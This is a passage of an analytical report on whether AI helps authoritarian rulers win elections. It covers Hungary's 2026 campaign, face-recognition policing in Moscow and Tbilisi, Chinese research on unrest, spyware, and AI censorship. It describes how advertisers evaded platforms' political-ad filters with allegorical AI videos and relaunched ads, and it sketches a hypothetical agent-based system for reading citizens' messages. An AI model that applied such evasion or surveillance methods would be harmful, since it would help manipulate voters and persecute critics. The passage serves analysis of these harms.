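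Paid promotion should have been impossible by then, because Meta and Google had stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union after September 2025, shortly before new EU rules on it took effect. Fidesz had the most to lose from this of anyone in Hungary. In the first nine months of 2025, its politicians, friendly media, allied groups and the government agencies it ran accounted for €9.2 million, or 87%, of Hungarian political ad spending on the two companies' platforms.

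Advertisers got around the ban because the platforms' filters had trouble recognizing a fictional story as political. Political Capital found that ads passed more easily if they were allegorical or left out well-known politicians, and AI made such stories easy to turn into video. Advertisers set up new Facebook pages only to buy ads, and some pages imitated the look of other opposition parties. *Hungary's 2026 Election* (Krekó, Demény and colleagues) reports that advertisers relaunched removed ads at once, and the new copies sometimes ran for hours before the platform removed them. Meta classified the Santa Claus ads as political only after they had stopped running.

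The most concentrated effort was in one district near Budapest, where the justice minister was standing for re-election. Two pages of unknown ownership, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 ads there. Four of their videos were each played between 182,000 and 210,000 times, in a district with about 76,000 eligible voters.

Pro-government media also circulated a fake Tisza programme, written by AI, with promises such as an extra tax on pets. A tabloid repeating these claims went to every household in the country despite a court ruling against them.

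The opposition used the same tools much less. A news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a small left-wing party, published six realistic AI videos mocking Hungarians abroad who vote for Orbán, and each had fewer than 350,000 plays.

### What the survey measured

In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that the polling firm Medián conducted for Political Capital between 23 and 26 March 2026, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had generated or altered. Political Capital's later study describes this as 73% of social media users, but Demény and colleagues' original report gives it as a share of all respondents. Among those who had seen such videos, 52% had at some point been unsure whether one was real, and 37% (about 27% of all adults) had believed one and later learned that it was fake. Of all respondents, 90% called the use of such videos in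 politics entirely unacceptable.

Political Capital infers from the 90% that the videos probably didn't have their intended effect. But a voter can object to fake videos in general and still come away from one more afraid of war. Voters may also dislike the practice but forgive the party they support.

The other figures depend on people noticing that a video was fake. Someone who never realized a video was fake would not be among the 37%, and might not be among the 73% either. Political Capital found that 88% of Tisza supporters reported seeing AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. The platforms may have shown more of the videos to Tisza supporters, or Fidesz supporters may have seen just as many and mistaken more of them for real. These explanations have opposite implications for how well the videos worked.

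Even with a perfect count of who saw the videos, researchers would have to compare how viewers and similar non-viewers voted to measure the videos' effect. Without that comparison, Fidesz's defeat is compatible with the videos having had no effect, having backfired or having kept it from losing by more. The district near Budapest is a better starting point because advertisers aimed hundreds of ads at it and none of those ads at its neighbours. A researcher could check whether Fidesz's vote fell less there than in similar districts, but with only one district, a popular or unpopular candidate could produce the same difference.

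Surveys about the war come closer to measuring persuasion, because they asked people whether they believed the campaign's main claim. The research group Policy Solutions found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Political Capital found that 62% of the public rejected Fidesz's claim that Kyiv and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, although 78% of government supporters accepted it. Fidesz evidently failed to win a majority for its central message, with or without AI, and the supporters who accepted it may have believed it already.

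### The operation against Tisza's IT staff

While Fidesz was attacking Magyar in public, someone was trying to take control of his party's computers. Direkt36's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party*, published on 24 March 2026 and drawing on police files, gives the fullest account. In February 2025 a stranger calling himself Henry began messaging a 19-year-old, known online as Gundalf, who had done volunteer IT work for Tisza. Henry threatened him at first and later promised a generous reward. He wanted to put his own person in charge of the party's systems, with a hidden way back in, and wrote, "Once we have that, we've practically won." The aim was to let his team shut the systems down before the election.

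Gundalf pretended to cooperate and sent screenshots to the 38-year-old specialist who protected the party's systems. The two men planned to expose Henry's team with a camera hidden in a belt. On 1 July, an anonymous tip accused them of planning to film children. The Constitution Protection Office, a domestic intelligence service that answers to the prime minister's office, pressed the police to act, and officers searched both men's premises a week later.

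The officers found nothing to support the accusation, but they found hundreds of screenshots of Henry's messages. According to Direkt36's source, police leaders told the investigators to concentrate on the belt and leave Henry alone. Both men then faced charges of misusing military equipment.

Tisza's data also leaked three times that year. In June 2025, someone leaked a list of activists from its Discord server, an online forum where volunteers organized, a day after Henry told Gundalf it would happen, and the party had to close the server. Personal data on nearly 20,000 people appeared online in October, and data on about 200,000 users of Tisza's app in November. Direkt36 found no evidence in its files that Henry's group had hacked the app, but DW's *Hungary's government accused of spying on opposition* (2026), citing a police officer's testimony, attributes the November leak to Orbán's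 apparatus. Fidesz blamed Ukraine, saying that Ukrainian developers had built the app.

The officer who had given Direkt36 the material was Captain Bence Szabó, a senior investigator in the police cybercrime unit. Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up* describes his on-camera interview. He said his superiors had not let his unit pursue Henry, so several officers investigated on their own and gave them the results. The officers suspected the Constitution Protection Office but had no direct evidence. The authorities searched Szabó's home and questioned him as a suspect for abuse of office. By 2 April, 2.5 million people had watched the interview.

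The government did not deny that the intelligence service was involved, but said it had been conducting a counterintelligence operation because the two IT specialists were linked to Ukrainian spies. It released an edited video of intelligence officers questioning Gundalf, and Orbán said Gundalf had admitted that Ukraine had recruited him. Telex's *Clearing up the scandal that has cast suspicion* (2026) points out that he makes no such admission in the video. He says he volunteered for Ukraine's cyber defence, and that someone in Kyiv once asked him to help attack Russian systems, which he took for a possible attempt to recruit him. He later claimed to have misled his interrogators on purpose, so neither version is very reliable.

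Other accounts suggest that Henry worked outside the intelligence service. Anonymous sources in Átlátszó's *Private Intelligence Service linked to minister Antal Rogán may have been spying* describe a private team of former agents and hackers around a company close to the minister who oversaw the intelligence services. They think this team may also have been behind the data leaks. The head of the Constitution Protection Office wrote that his own officers were still trying to establish who Henry was. Telex could not rule out a foreign intelligence service or criminals. DW noted that there was no evidence that Orbán himself had ordered the operation.

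The new government has since opened the files but released few of them to the public. In June, Panyi (2026) reported in *Magyar Purges Orbán-Era Spy Chiefs, Names Russia Hybrid Warfare Expert* that the government had dismissed every Orbán-era intelligence chief. On 4 November, prosecutors handed police part of the case, which now covers suspected espionage and unlawful surveillance, according to ma.hu's *Kémkedés gyanúja miatt is nyomoznak a Gundalf-ügyben* (2026).

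On 4 December, Magyar said an internal review had found that the Constitution Protection Office spied on the opposition and government critics without justification. Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice* reports that the review covers the raid on the IT specialists and that Magyar hopes a parliamentary committee will declassify parts of it. Magyar has access to evidence that journalists lacked, but he is also the alleged victim and Orbán's rival, so the review will be stronger evidence once outsiders can read it.

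The affair provides little evidence about AI surveillance. Átlátszó's sources mention AI tools in passing, along with commercial spyware, but the police files describe old methods, namely a recruiter, informants, a false tip and a search. Whoever was behind Henry already knew whom to target. The operation was vulnerable because the intelligence service needed the police to carry out the search. It was meant to damage Tisza, but after Szabó defected it became a scandal for the government less than three weeks before the vote.

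### Why Fidesz lost

Hungarians had material reasons to want a new government. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, notes that inflation had been the highest in the EU for two years while the economy stagnated. The EU had also frozen billions of euros in development funds over rule-of-law violations. Tisza campaigned on falling living standards, corruption, and poor hospitals and schools. These grievances were probably the main source of demand for change, but they can't explain the result by themselves, because Orbán had for years persuaded voters to blame such problems on Brussels, migrants or Ukraine, as Political Capital observes.

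Voters also needed an alternative to Fidesz. Earlier opponents came mostly from a divided left, and their united front failed in 2022. Magyar had been a Fidesz member for twenty years and took up the same patriotic, centre-right position as Orbán, which let him win over conservative voters, much as Mahathir did in Malaysia. He refused to join the older opposition parties but still attracted most of their voters. In the 2024 European elections, his party, Tisza, won 30% of the vote three months after its founding.

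His rallies may also have mattered because people had been hiding their views. In villages where the mayor controlled public jobs, Ésik writes, people kept "carefully blank faces" and did not talk about politics outside their closest circle. This is the preference falsification that Kuran described. Growing crowds and Tisza signs in the windows of ordinary houses showed people that their neighbours felt the same way. By Ésik's account, Fidesz's vote fell only a little from its 2022 peak of 2.8 million. Tisza won mainly because more than three million people voted for it. Ésik says others had written off many of these voters as permanently passive.

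The end of paid political advertising weakened Fidesz's main advantage online. Political Capital thinks this made the online contest much more equal, even though some ads still ran. In the final week, politicians on Fidesz's side posted about two and a half times as much as those on Tisza's side but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions.

But the advertising ban came too late to explain how Tisza took the lead. In June 2025, while Fidesz could still buy all the ads it wanted, Medián found that 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and that 42% expected Tisza to win, compared with 38% for Fidesz. The ban may have kept Fidesz from recovering. The AI videos in the table also came after Tisza had pulled ahead, so Fidesz was using them to try to win back voters.

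Political Capital also credits Magyar with warning voters about smears before they appeared. Psychologists call this "prebunking", and experiments suggest that people resist a manipulative message better if they have first seen a weakened version of it. Early in 2026, someone released a photograph of a hotel bed and hinted that a sex tape would follow. Magyar's supporters responded with AI-generated pictures of couples in bed, including Orbán and Vladimir Putin, and no tape appeared. Scheppele thinks that by then nobody could have told a real recording from the fakes. Such warnings probably weakened some attacks, but no survey compared voters who had heard them with voters who had not.

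EU membership limited what Orbán could do to his challenger. When prosecutors sought to charge Magyar with throwing another man's phone into the Danube after a bar brawl, the European Parliament, where he held a seat, refused to lift his immunity. EU rules also prompted the platforms to stop selling political ads, and the EU's freeze on funds hurt the government's economic record. This fits Levitsky and Way's finding that close ties to the West make rulers easier to remove. But Hungary was in the EU during all four of Orbán's victories since 2010, so membership can't explain why he lost in 2026 rather than earlier.

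Fidesz seems to have overestimated its support. Pollsters close to the government, such as the Nézőpont Institute, kept reporting large Fidesz leads, while Medián forecast its defeat. According to Ésik, the ruling camp openly ridiculed the independent pollsters. "We deceived ourselves," one Fidesz politician admitted after the election.

Orbán's camp could read accurate polls in the news but chose the flattering ones, and the party may have missed its chance to protect itself as a result. Fidesz had enough seats to rewrite any law, so it could have abolished winner compensation once that rule began to favour Tisza. In Cambodia, Hun Sen believed the outside pollsters who told him that the opposition was gaining, and he shut it down. Fidesz's choice of polls suggests that better information from AI would not have helped it much.

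If people close to the government ran the operation against Tisza, not everyone near it can have been complacent. In April 2025 Henry wrote that his "management" had recognized almost a year earlier that the little party would be a serious problem. Some officials may have understood the danger while the leadership still expected to win.

Grievances and a credible challenger seem to be the main reasons for Fidesz's defeat, since both were in place before the advertising ban, the AI videos and the spying scandal. The other factors probably made it harder for Fidesz to catch up.

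### Was Hungary authoritarian, and was the AI good enough to be a test?

Rulers of competitive authoritarian regimes can lose elections, so Orbán's defeat does not prove that Hungary was never authoritarian, even though he conceded the same night and handed over power. The test is whether the field was tilted. Scheppele writes that the media under Orbán's control gave Magyar no airtime. The government used public money and the intelligence service's recordings for its campaign, and the law multiplied the seats of the largest party. Magyar's victory shows that these advantages were not enough against a party with his level of support, but it is not evidence that they were fair.

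The objection is right that Hungary was a mild case. Its ruler did not ban his main rival or send police against crowds, so the election result there is weaker evidence about countries such as Cambodia, where a ruler can do both.

It is also too early to call the turnover a democratization. Tisza's constitutional majority gives it the same power Orbán had, and it has amended the constitution to end the terms of the president and the head of the constitutional court. In July, prosecutors investigating embezzlement raided offices that housed Fidesz's data servers (Spike 2026, *Hungarian prosecutors raid Orbán party's data center in embezzlement probe*). Orbán says the aim is to make it impossible for his party to operate and that Hungary is no longer a democracy. Tisza denies this, according to Shepparton News. Removing Orbán's appointees may be necessary to restore independent courts, but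 a party that wanted to capture the courts would start the same way. A clearer sign of democratization will be whether Tisza gives up the electoral rules that now favour it.

A second objection is that Fidesz's use of AI was too crude to test what more advanced AI could do. Fidesz mostly broadcast the same short films to everyone. As far as anyone has reported, it did not use chatbots to talk to voters individually or tailor its arguments to each person's worries. Newer systems can do both much better than the tools of 2025.

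Better-looking videos probably would not have saved Fidesz, though. More than a third of those who noticed AI videos had already believed a fake one, so the technology was good enough to deceive people, and the most-played video was obviously a cartoon. The bigger problem was that most voters rejected the videos' message, which they could compare with their own experience of prices and hospitals. A system that could discuss those experiences with each voter might do better, but Hungary's election is not evidence either way on that. The result is evidence against the simpler expectation that a ruler with plenty of money, friendly media and many AI-generated attacks can make a popular challenger unelectable.

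## Whether AI surveillance can stop an opposition from organizing

Fidesz used AI mainly to change what voters thought of its rival. Georgian Dream, which has governed Georgia since 2012, has used it to identify and fine anti-government protesters. Most of the evidence on AI surveillance concerns street protests. Election campaigns are a different target for surveillance because much campaigning is legal and public, and voting is secret.

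### From a face in the crowd to a fine

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist whom the police had arrested for protesting. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes how the police found him. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* gives a similar account of a lecturer in Tbilisi, whom it calls Nino. She joined the protests that began in late 2024, when the Georgian government suspended talks on joining the European Union after a disputed election.

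| Step | Glukhin, Moscow | Nino, Tbilisi |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the protest | Officers searching the internet find a photograph on a public Telegram channel | Cameras around parliament film the crowd |
| Capture a face | Officers take screenshots from Telegram and from metro recordings | Software pauses on each face for a few seconds, or an operator zooms in |
| Find the name | Police identify him within three days, apparently by face recognition | Software compares the face with photographs in the civil registry |
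| Reach the person | Police go to his home, then arrest him in the metro | A judge's assistant telephones her |
| Build the case | Officers watch recordings from 22 more cameras and print stills | The court watches footage from the cameras |
| Punish | A court fines him 20,000 roubles (€283) | A court fines her 5,000 lari (€1,620), and her bank accounts freeze five months later |

Face recognition saves the most work when the police have a picture of a stranger and need a name. In Glukhin's case, officers did nearly everything else by hand. After arresting him, the police asked for 20 minutes of recordings from each of the 22 cameras, more than seven hours in all.

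The police reports do not record how officers identified Glukhin, but he said they told him they had used the metro cameras. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this, partly on evidence from OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests. The Court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had stopped recognising the Court the year before, and its police have kept using the cameras.

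Georgia has automated more of the process. Since 2013 its interior ministry has bought face recognition software called Polyface from a company in Moscow. The software can search a crowd face by face without an operator and alert officers when a camera picks up someone on a list they have loaded. Officers can also steer a camera toward one person and look up that face.

Even so, the ministry seems to have needed more staff, since its older licence let up to 30 officials use the software at once and the newer one has no limit. Nona Kurdovanidze, head of the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, thinks people steer at least some of the cameras. One camera stayed on a sheet of paper a protester was holding long enough for someone to read it, according to InterPressNews' *Ministry of Internal Affairs is using facial recognition technology against peaceful demonstrators*.

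Fining people also takes fewer officers than arresting them. Nobody had to detain Nino, and the court never sent her the ticket. The lawyers' association counted at least 2 million lari in fines on protesters by March 2025, which equals 400 fines at the full rate.

### Unrest and face recognition in China

The strongest evidence that such systems reduce unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by Beraja and colleagues of Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used news reports to count 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with face recognition companies.

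A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) in a prefecture led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases of face recognition technology the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because if places with more unrest buy more of it, a simple comparison can find more unrest where there is more face recognition even if the technology is effective.

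Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Weather can make unrest more likely, for instance when a storm causes hardship, or less likely, for instance when rain keeps people at home. They used a statistical procedure to find the combinations of weather conditions, and of unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, that best predicted local unrest. Buying face recognition doesn't change the weather, so if the same conditions lead to less unrest in a prefecture that has bought more of it, the technology is a likely reason.

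The study found that one standard deviation more face recognition cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. For example, if favourable weather would otherwise have brought 12 incidents, a prefecture with that much more face recognition would have about nine, and one that also had more cameras would have about six.

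The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no such effect, so the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Controlling for how many officers the police had hired also made little difference. However, the police did not buy the technology at random, and forces that bought a lot of it may have changed their methods in other ways.

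The police also hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the Georgian ministry's wish for more people at screens.

The study measures unrest, which is broader than protest and different from political organization. About a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. In average weather, prefectures with more face recognition had about as much unrest as others. The technology seems to have kept some outbreaks small or stopped them, without making people less discontented. This is compatible with the China Dissent Monitor's finding that protests have become more common. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

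The contracts date from before 2020, when police software could match faces but could not read and summarise a conversation. No later study has used a comparable method to measure how language models affect unrest.

### Countries where the opposition is legal

The Chinese result may not carry over to competitive authoritarian regimes, where people too frightened to protest can still vote against the government. Face recognition may also work less well there, because many of these governments keep worse records on their citizens than China does.

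*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136 others. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy from China. These governments had not been buying more in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such increase.

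Among autocracies and weak democracies that imported relatively large amounts of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one of 21 became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

The quality of elections declined more in countries that imported more surveillance technology during unrest. Beraja and colleagues caution that the imports may not have caused the decline, because a ruler who decides to tighten control may buy cameras and interfere with elections at the same time. Governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which supports this explanation.

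More governments are using digital tools against their critics, although the available figures are only a rough guide. Feldstein and Joshi report that 86 countries scored above the average for digital repression in 2021 and 91 in 2025. They find increases in countries that used to score low, including Argentina, Italy and the United States. This count is a poor measure of spread, because it would stay the same if every country's score doubled. The index also doesn't measure whether repression worked.

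### Moscow

By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 public cameras had live face recognition. At first, the police used it mostly to find people after a protest. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* counted at least 454 detentions in the aftermath of protests in 2021. Of these, 363 followed a rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 21 April. Arresting people days later lets the police avoid confronting a crowd, and many protesters will not see the arrests.

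After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its police began stopping people on their way to protests. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and interviewed people the police had detained in the metro. Officers told 28 of the 29 interviewees that the facial recognition system had recognised them, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. OVD-Info counted 141 of these preventive detentions in 2022.

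Because the police were looking for known people, they avoided the false alarms that come from searching a whole population for rare opponents. They have since used the same method for other purposes. In October 2025, *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (The Moscow Times) reported that police had detained a 19-year-old in the metro while he was contesting his conscription in court. A rights group said about 20 other young men were at the conscription centre in similar circumstances. A competitive authoritarian government could use the same method to detain known opposition organizers for a few hours on the day of a rally.

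Large protests have become rare in Russia since 2022, but the cameras are only one possible reason. In the same period, the government made criticism of the war punishable by long prison sentences, and it had already banned Navalny's organization. Russia is a closed autocracy, so Moscow is better evidence of what the police can do with the cameras than of how the cameras would affect an opposition that can win elections.

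### Tbilisi

In Georgia, violence did not stop the protests. The police detained at least 486 people in November and December 2024, and the Public Defender's Office recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, but protests still spread to 37 of the country's 55 cities. Then people began to receive fines for protests they had attended weeks or months earlier.

AlgorithmWatch concludes that the cameras reduced attendance at the protests when force could not. Several people it interviewed cited the cameras and fines as reasons they had stopped going or went much less often. By mid-2026, hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were still gathering outside parliament each evening, far fewer than at the start.

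The government changed several other things at the same time. It raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, banned face coverings, seized the funds that activists had set up to pay fines, and later made blocking a road a crime. Better identification and higher fines multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed. Suppose the police could once identify one road-blocker in 50 and can now identify one in two:

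| | 500-lari fine | 5,000-lari fine |
|---|---|---|
| One in 50 identified | 10 lari | 100 lari |
| One in two identified | 250 lari | 2,500 lari |

The table gives the average cost of a night's protest. A fine deters few people if hardly anyone has to pay it or if it is small, even when the cameras are good.

Georgia's experience also complicates two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's arguments. They expect mistakes to weaken surveillance, but the software identified Nino correctly, and she disputed the charge instead. The footage showed her trying to cross the road, and the court treated this as starting a blockade. When the law forbids almost every form of protest, the police can punish nearly anyone the cameras recognise, so the state no longer needs software that can tell organizers from bystanders.

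They also expect citizens to adapt. Georgians did, but adapting weakened the protests. People stopped chanting, carrying posters and wearing distinctive clothes, and some avoided standing near well-known activists. Nino found that she could no longer recognise friends in the crowd when everyone wore a mask. Luka, who still protests, is angry with people who stopped going because of the fines.

Yet the protests have not ended. The demonstration of 12 November 2026 was the 715th in as many days, according to Caucasian Knot's *Демонстранты в Тбилиси возмущены штрафами за исполнение протестной песни*. Protesters were angry that a court had fined the singer Sopho Batilashvili for performing a protest song. JAMnews' *Singer fined over song* (2026) quotes her as saying that the authorities now arrest people "for almost anything" if they protest or support those who do. The government has had to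 keep adding penalties to reduce the movement's size, and a core of protesters remains.

### Phones in Serbia and Africa

Police can use cameras to identify people who attended a protest, and they can also learn from phones who planned it. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of activists and journalists, and had then installed spyware called NoviSpy on some of them. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) also lists Serbia among its cases of authoritarian spyware use.

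Few people were known to have been targeted, and officers usually needed physical access to the phone. Organizing did not fall, and the student protests that were already spreading when Amnesty published its findings grew into the largest the country had seen in decades. The students' list won the election of October 2026. The students made decisions in open assemblies and avoided naming leaders, which probably made any one phone less useful to the police. The number of phones the authorities read is unknown, so we can't tell how much the spyware slowed the students.

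Governments in Africa have spent more than $2 billion on surveillance technology, but most of the purchases are for systems that can also catch thieves and manage traffic, and there is no comparable count of the opponents they have helped to catch. Beraja and colleagues cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation as a reason to suspect political use. It reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia read the private messages of government opponents, which Huawei denied.

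In Uganda, according to the newspaper, the police used what they learned to stop rallies by the opposition politician Bobi Wine. He still ran for president in 2021 and came second, with about 35% of the official vote. Zambia's competitive authoritarian government reportedly read its critics' messages and still lost the presidency to Hichilema by about 20 points, two years after the report. Neither result proves that the spying had no effect, since both men might have done better without it, but in Zambia it did not keep the government in power.

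### Why cameras did not prevent the uprising in Iran

Iran installed AI cameras in its streets after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, to find women who broke the rule that they cover their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept breaking the rule. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The government stayed in power by shooting protesters and bringing in foreign militias. More than 30,000 people may have died.

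The number of protesters probably explains much of the difference between Iran and Georgia. Suppose the authorities can identify, charge and punish 2,000 people a month. If 2,000 people protest regularly, each can expect a penalty. If 200,000 do, each faces a 1% risk a month. Better software raises the number of people the state can punish, but a sudden uprising can grow much faster. Surveillance therefore seems better suited to wearing down a small, persistent movement than to stopping a mass uprising already under way.

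A government might still use surveillance to keep a movement from reaching that size. Iran's government failed to do this, but its cameras were meant for enforcing the dress code, and it may not have had good tools for finding organizers. Iran's clerical authorities also decide who may run for office, so Iranians could not have voted the rulers out. In a competitive authoritarian regime, some of the same anger might have gone into an election campaign.

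### What would change if software could read everyone's messages

In most of these cases, the police learned who had attended a protest only after it happened. AI agents could help them act earlier. Feldstein and Joshi write that AI already lets security forces go through personal messages, bank records, location data and social media posts much faster than they could by hand, and draw conclusions about individuals.

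Governments and people working for them have already tried some of this surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus system, which searches online text for forbidden material and monitors people who share it, and Iranian software that estimates public opinion from what people write. It also describes ChatGPT accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had fixed code for a social media monitoring tool and written promotional material about sending its results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who watched protests abroad.

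A made-up example shows how much work agents could save. Suppose the people of a small country send 200 million messages a day and a clerk can read 5,000. Reading them all would take 40,000 clerks. If an agent reads them and passes on one in 10,000, the police receive 20,000 messages a day, which four clerks could read. But if each message needs an hour of checking, the police need 2,500 officers working eight-hour days. Agents could do the checking too, by comparing each message with the sender's calls, payments and travel. If they drop 99% of the cases, 25 officers can look into the remaining 200.

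The police first need access to the messages. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt them so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt them. To read them, the authorities must break into one of those phones, as in Serbia, or get someone into the group chat. One of the Georgians AlgorithmWatch interviewed has moved all her conversations to Signal. If AI made breaking into phones cheap, governments could do it to thousands of people instead of a few dozen, and encryption would protect them much less.

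AI agents would probably help most against people the government already suspects, because searching everyone would still produce too many false alarms. A legal party is an easy target because it has known officials, member lists and chat groups that strangers can join. With agents, a small intelligence service could follow every local organizer of a national party and notice when a group plans a march, quarrels over candidates or runs short of money.

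### Protest and election campaigns

A government can learn much of a party's plans without surveillance, because the party announces its rallies and publishes its candidates' names. It can also ban a rally or arrest a candidate without AI. Reading messages mainly gives it advance warning and embarrassing material. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies spyware, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was managing the campaign of Poland's main opposition party. Polish state television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The ruling party won that election and lost power four years later. The attempt to take over Tisza's computers in Hungary also failed to stop the party.

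Surveillance can do more harm to the parts of a campaign that require ordinary people to identify themselves, such as poll observation. A full parallel count in a country with 10,000 polling stations needs at least 10,000 observers, and parties often have to give their names to the election commission. AI could search state records for observers with tax debts or relatives in government jobs, and officials could then pressure a few hundred of them in the most closely contested districts. Donors are vulnerable too, as the Georgian government showed when it seized the protesters' funds.

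People also learn from rallies what their neighbours think, as they did from Magyar's in Hungarian villages. If villagers had expected a camera to record their faces and the mayor to see a list of who attended, fewer might have come, and those at home would have gone on thinking they were alone in their views. In July 2026 the Georgian minister Mamuka Mdinaradze said the government would try to install face recognition cameras throughout the country, not only in central Tbilisi (Kokaia 2026, *Mdinaradze*). He presented the plan as a measure against crime, but the cameras would also cover the squares where parties hold rallies.

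AI surveillance doesn't stop people from voting against the government in private. A ruler who frightens people away from rallies may still lose, and he may overestimate his support because the squares are empty. AI surveillance is therefore likely to help a ruler more after a stolen election than before an honest count. Milošević fell in 2000 because people came out to defend the result. Georgian Dream faced the same kind of protest after the 2024 election and has outlasted it so far, helped by its cameras, courts and police.

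Georgians are due to elect a new parliament in 2028. If the people who stopped going to protests vote against the ruling party, Georgian Dream, the cameras will have kept them off the streets without protecting the party at the polls. Georgian Dream may not take that risk. In 2025 it asked the Constitutional Court to ban its main rivals, and a ban would bring the country close to closed authoritarian rule.

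## Whether AI censorship and propaganda win elections

Besides watching his opponents, a ruler who has to win elections needs to influence what voters know and whom they trust. He can try to do this by using AI to delete what his opponents publish, to publish so much himself that voters see little else, or to influence the answers chatbots give to political questions.

### Deleting what opponents publish

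China has the most developed censorship system. Chinese social media companies check posts against lists of forbidden words, and software deletes a match or sends it to a human reviewer, as ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains. Models that interpret text, pictures and video now do much of the sorting. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that Baidu sells to other firms. Its models estimate how likely each item is to break the rules, and the system uses that estimate to decide whether to block the item, slow its spread or queue it for a person. Reviewers handle satire and coded language, and their decisions become training data for the next version. A leaked dataset, apparently for a system of this kind, sorts content into 38 categories, from sport to politically controversial subjects, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its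 AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) gives an example of how fast this censorship works. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about it. The message appeared on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

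People are less likely to notice when a platform shows a post to fewer users instead of deleting it. Ryan and colleagues describe ranking systems that push sensitive posts down the search results and promote patriotic ones, so that official views look popular and critics look few.

AI has not replaced human censors. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) counted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had much effect on hiring. Today's chatbots had barely appeared by 2022. But in about 100 advertisements from 2025 that Ryan and colleagues read, companies still wanted reviewers with "political acumen", usually for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Models struggle with new memes and with a party line that keeps changing. Ryan and colleagues expect better models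 to reduce the need for reviewers.

A competitive authoritarian ruler can copy only part of this system. Chinese companies censor because the state can shut them down if they don't. The Open Technology Fund reports that after a letter calling on Xi to resign appeared on the website of Watching News in 2016, the authorities arrested its staff and suspended the company. Voters in most competitive authoritarian regimes use Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and TikTok, whose owners are out of their government's reach. Opposition newspapers are also legal, so they can republish a deleted post the same day and report the deletion. Deletion works better against people whose complaints no newspaper will publicize, such as villagers criticizing a local official.

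Governments can still buy equipment that works on their country's own network without Facebook's help. Law reports that leaked documents analysed by the research group InterSecLab show China exporting such technology. AI flags users or traffic that look suspicious, and human analysts check the alerts and adjust the system.

### Internet shutdowns

A government that can't make foreign platforms delete posts can block them. In January 2021 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts linked to Uganda's information ministry. President Yoweri Museveni blocked Facebook in retaliation, and his government shut down the whole internet on the evening before the election and kept it off for more than four days. Tanzania's government cut internet access on election day in October 2025, as protests broke out over a vote from which the authorities had excluded the main challengers. Zambia's government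 restricted only WhatsApp and similar services in 2021.

An internet shutdown keeps observers from sending photographs of result sheets and makes it harder for crowds to gather. But it also stops shops from taking payments, angers people with no interest in politics, and shows everyone that the government is worried. Nepal's government fell after blocking social media.

AI might let governments replace some internet shutdowns with narrower measures. Equipment that recognises suspicious traffic could slow particular users' connections while banks and shops stay online. But encryption hides the content of WhatsApp messages, so a network filter can't block a photograph of a result sheet while letting a family photograph through. Eddie Yang's research also suggests that censorship models do worst in a crisis, which is when governments resort to shutdowns. So AI is more likely to replace a shutdown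 in an ordinary month than on the night of a disputed count.

### Flooding voters with content

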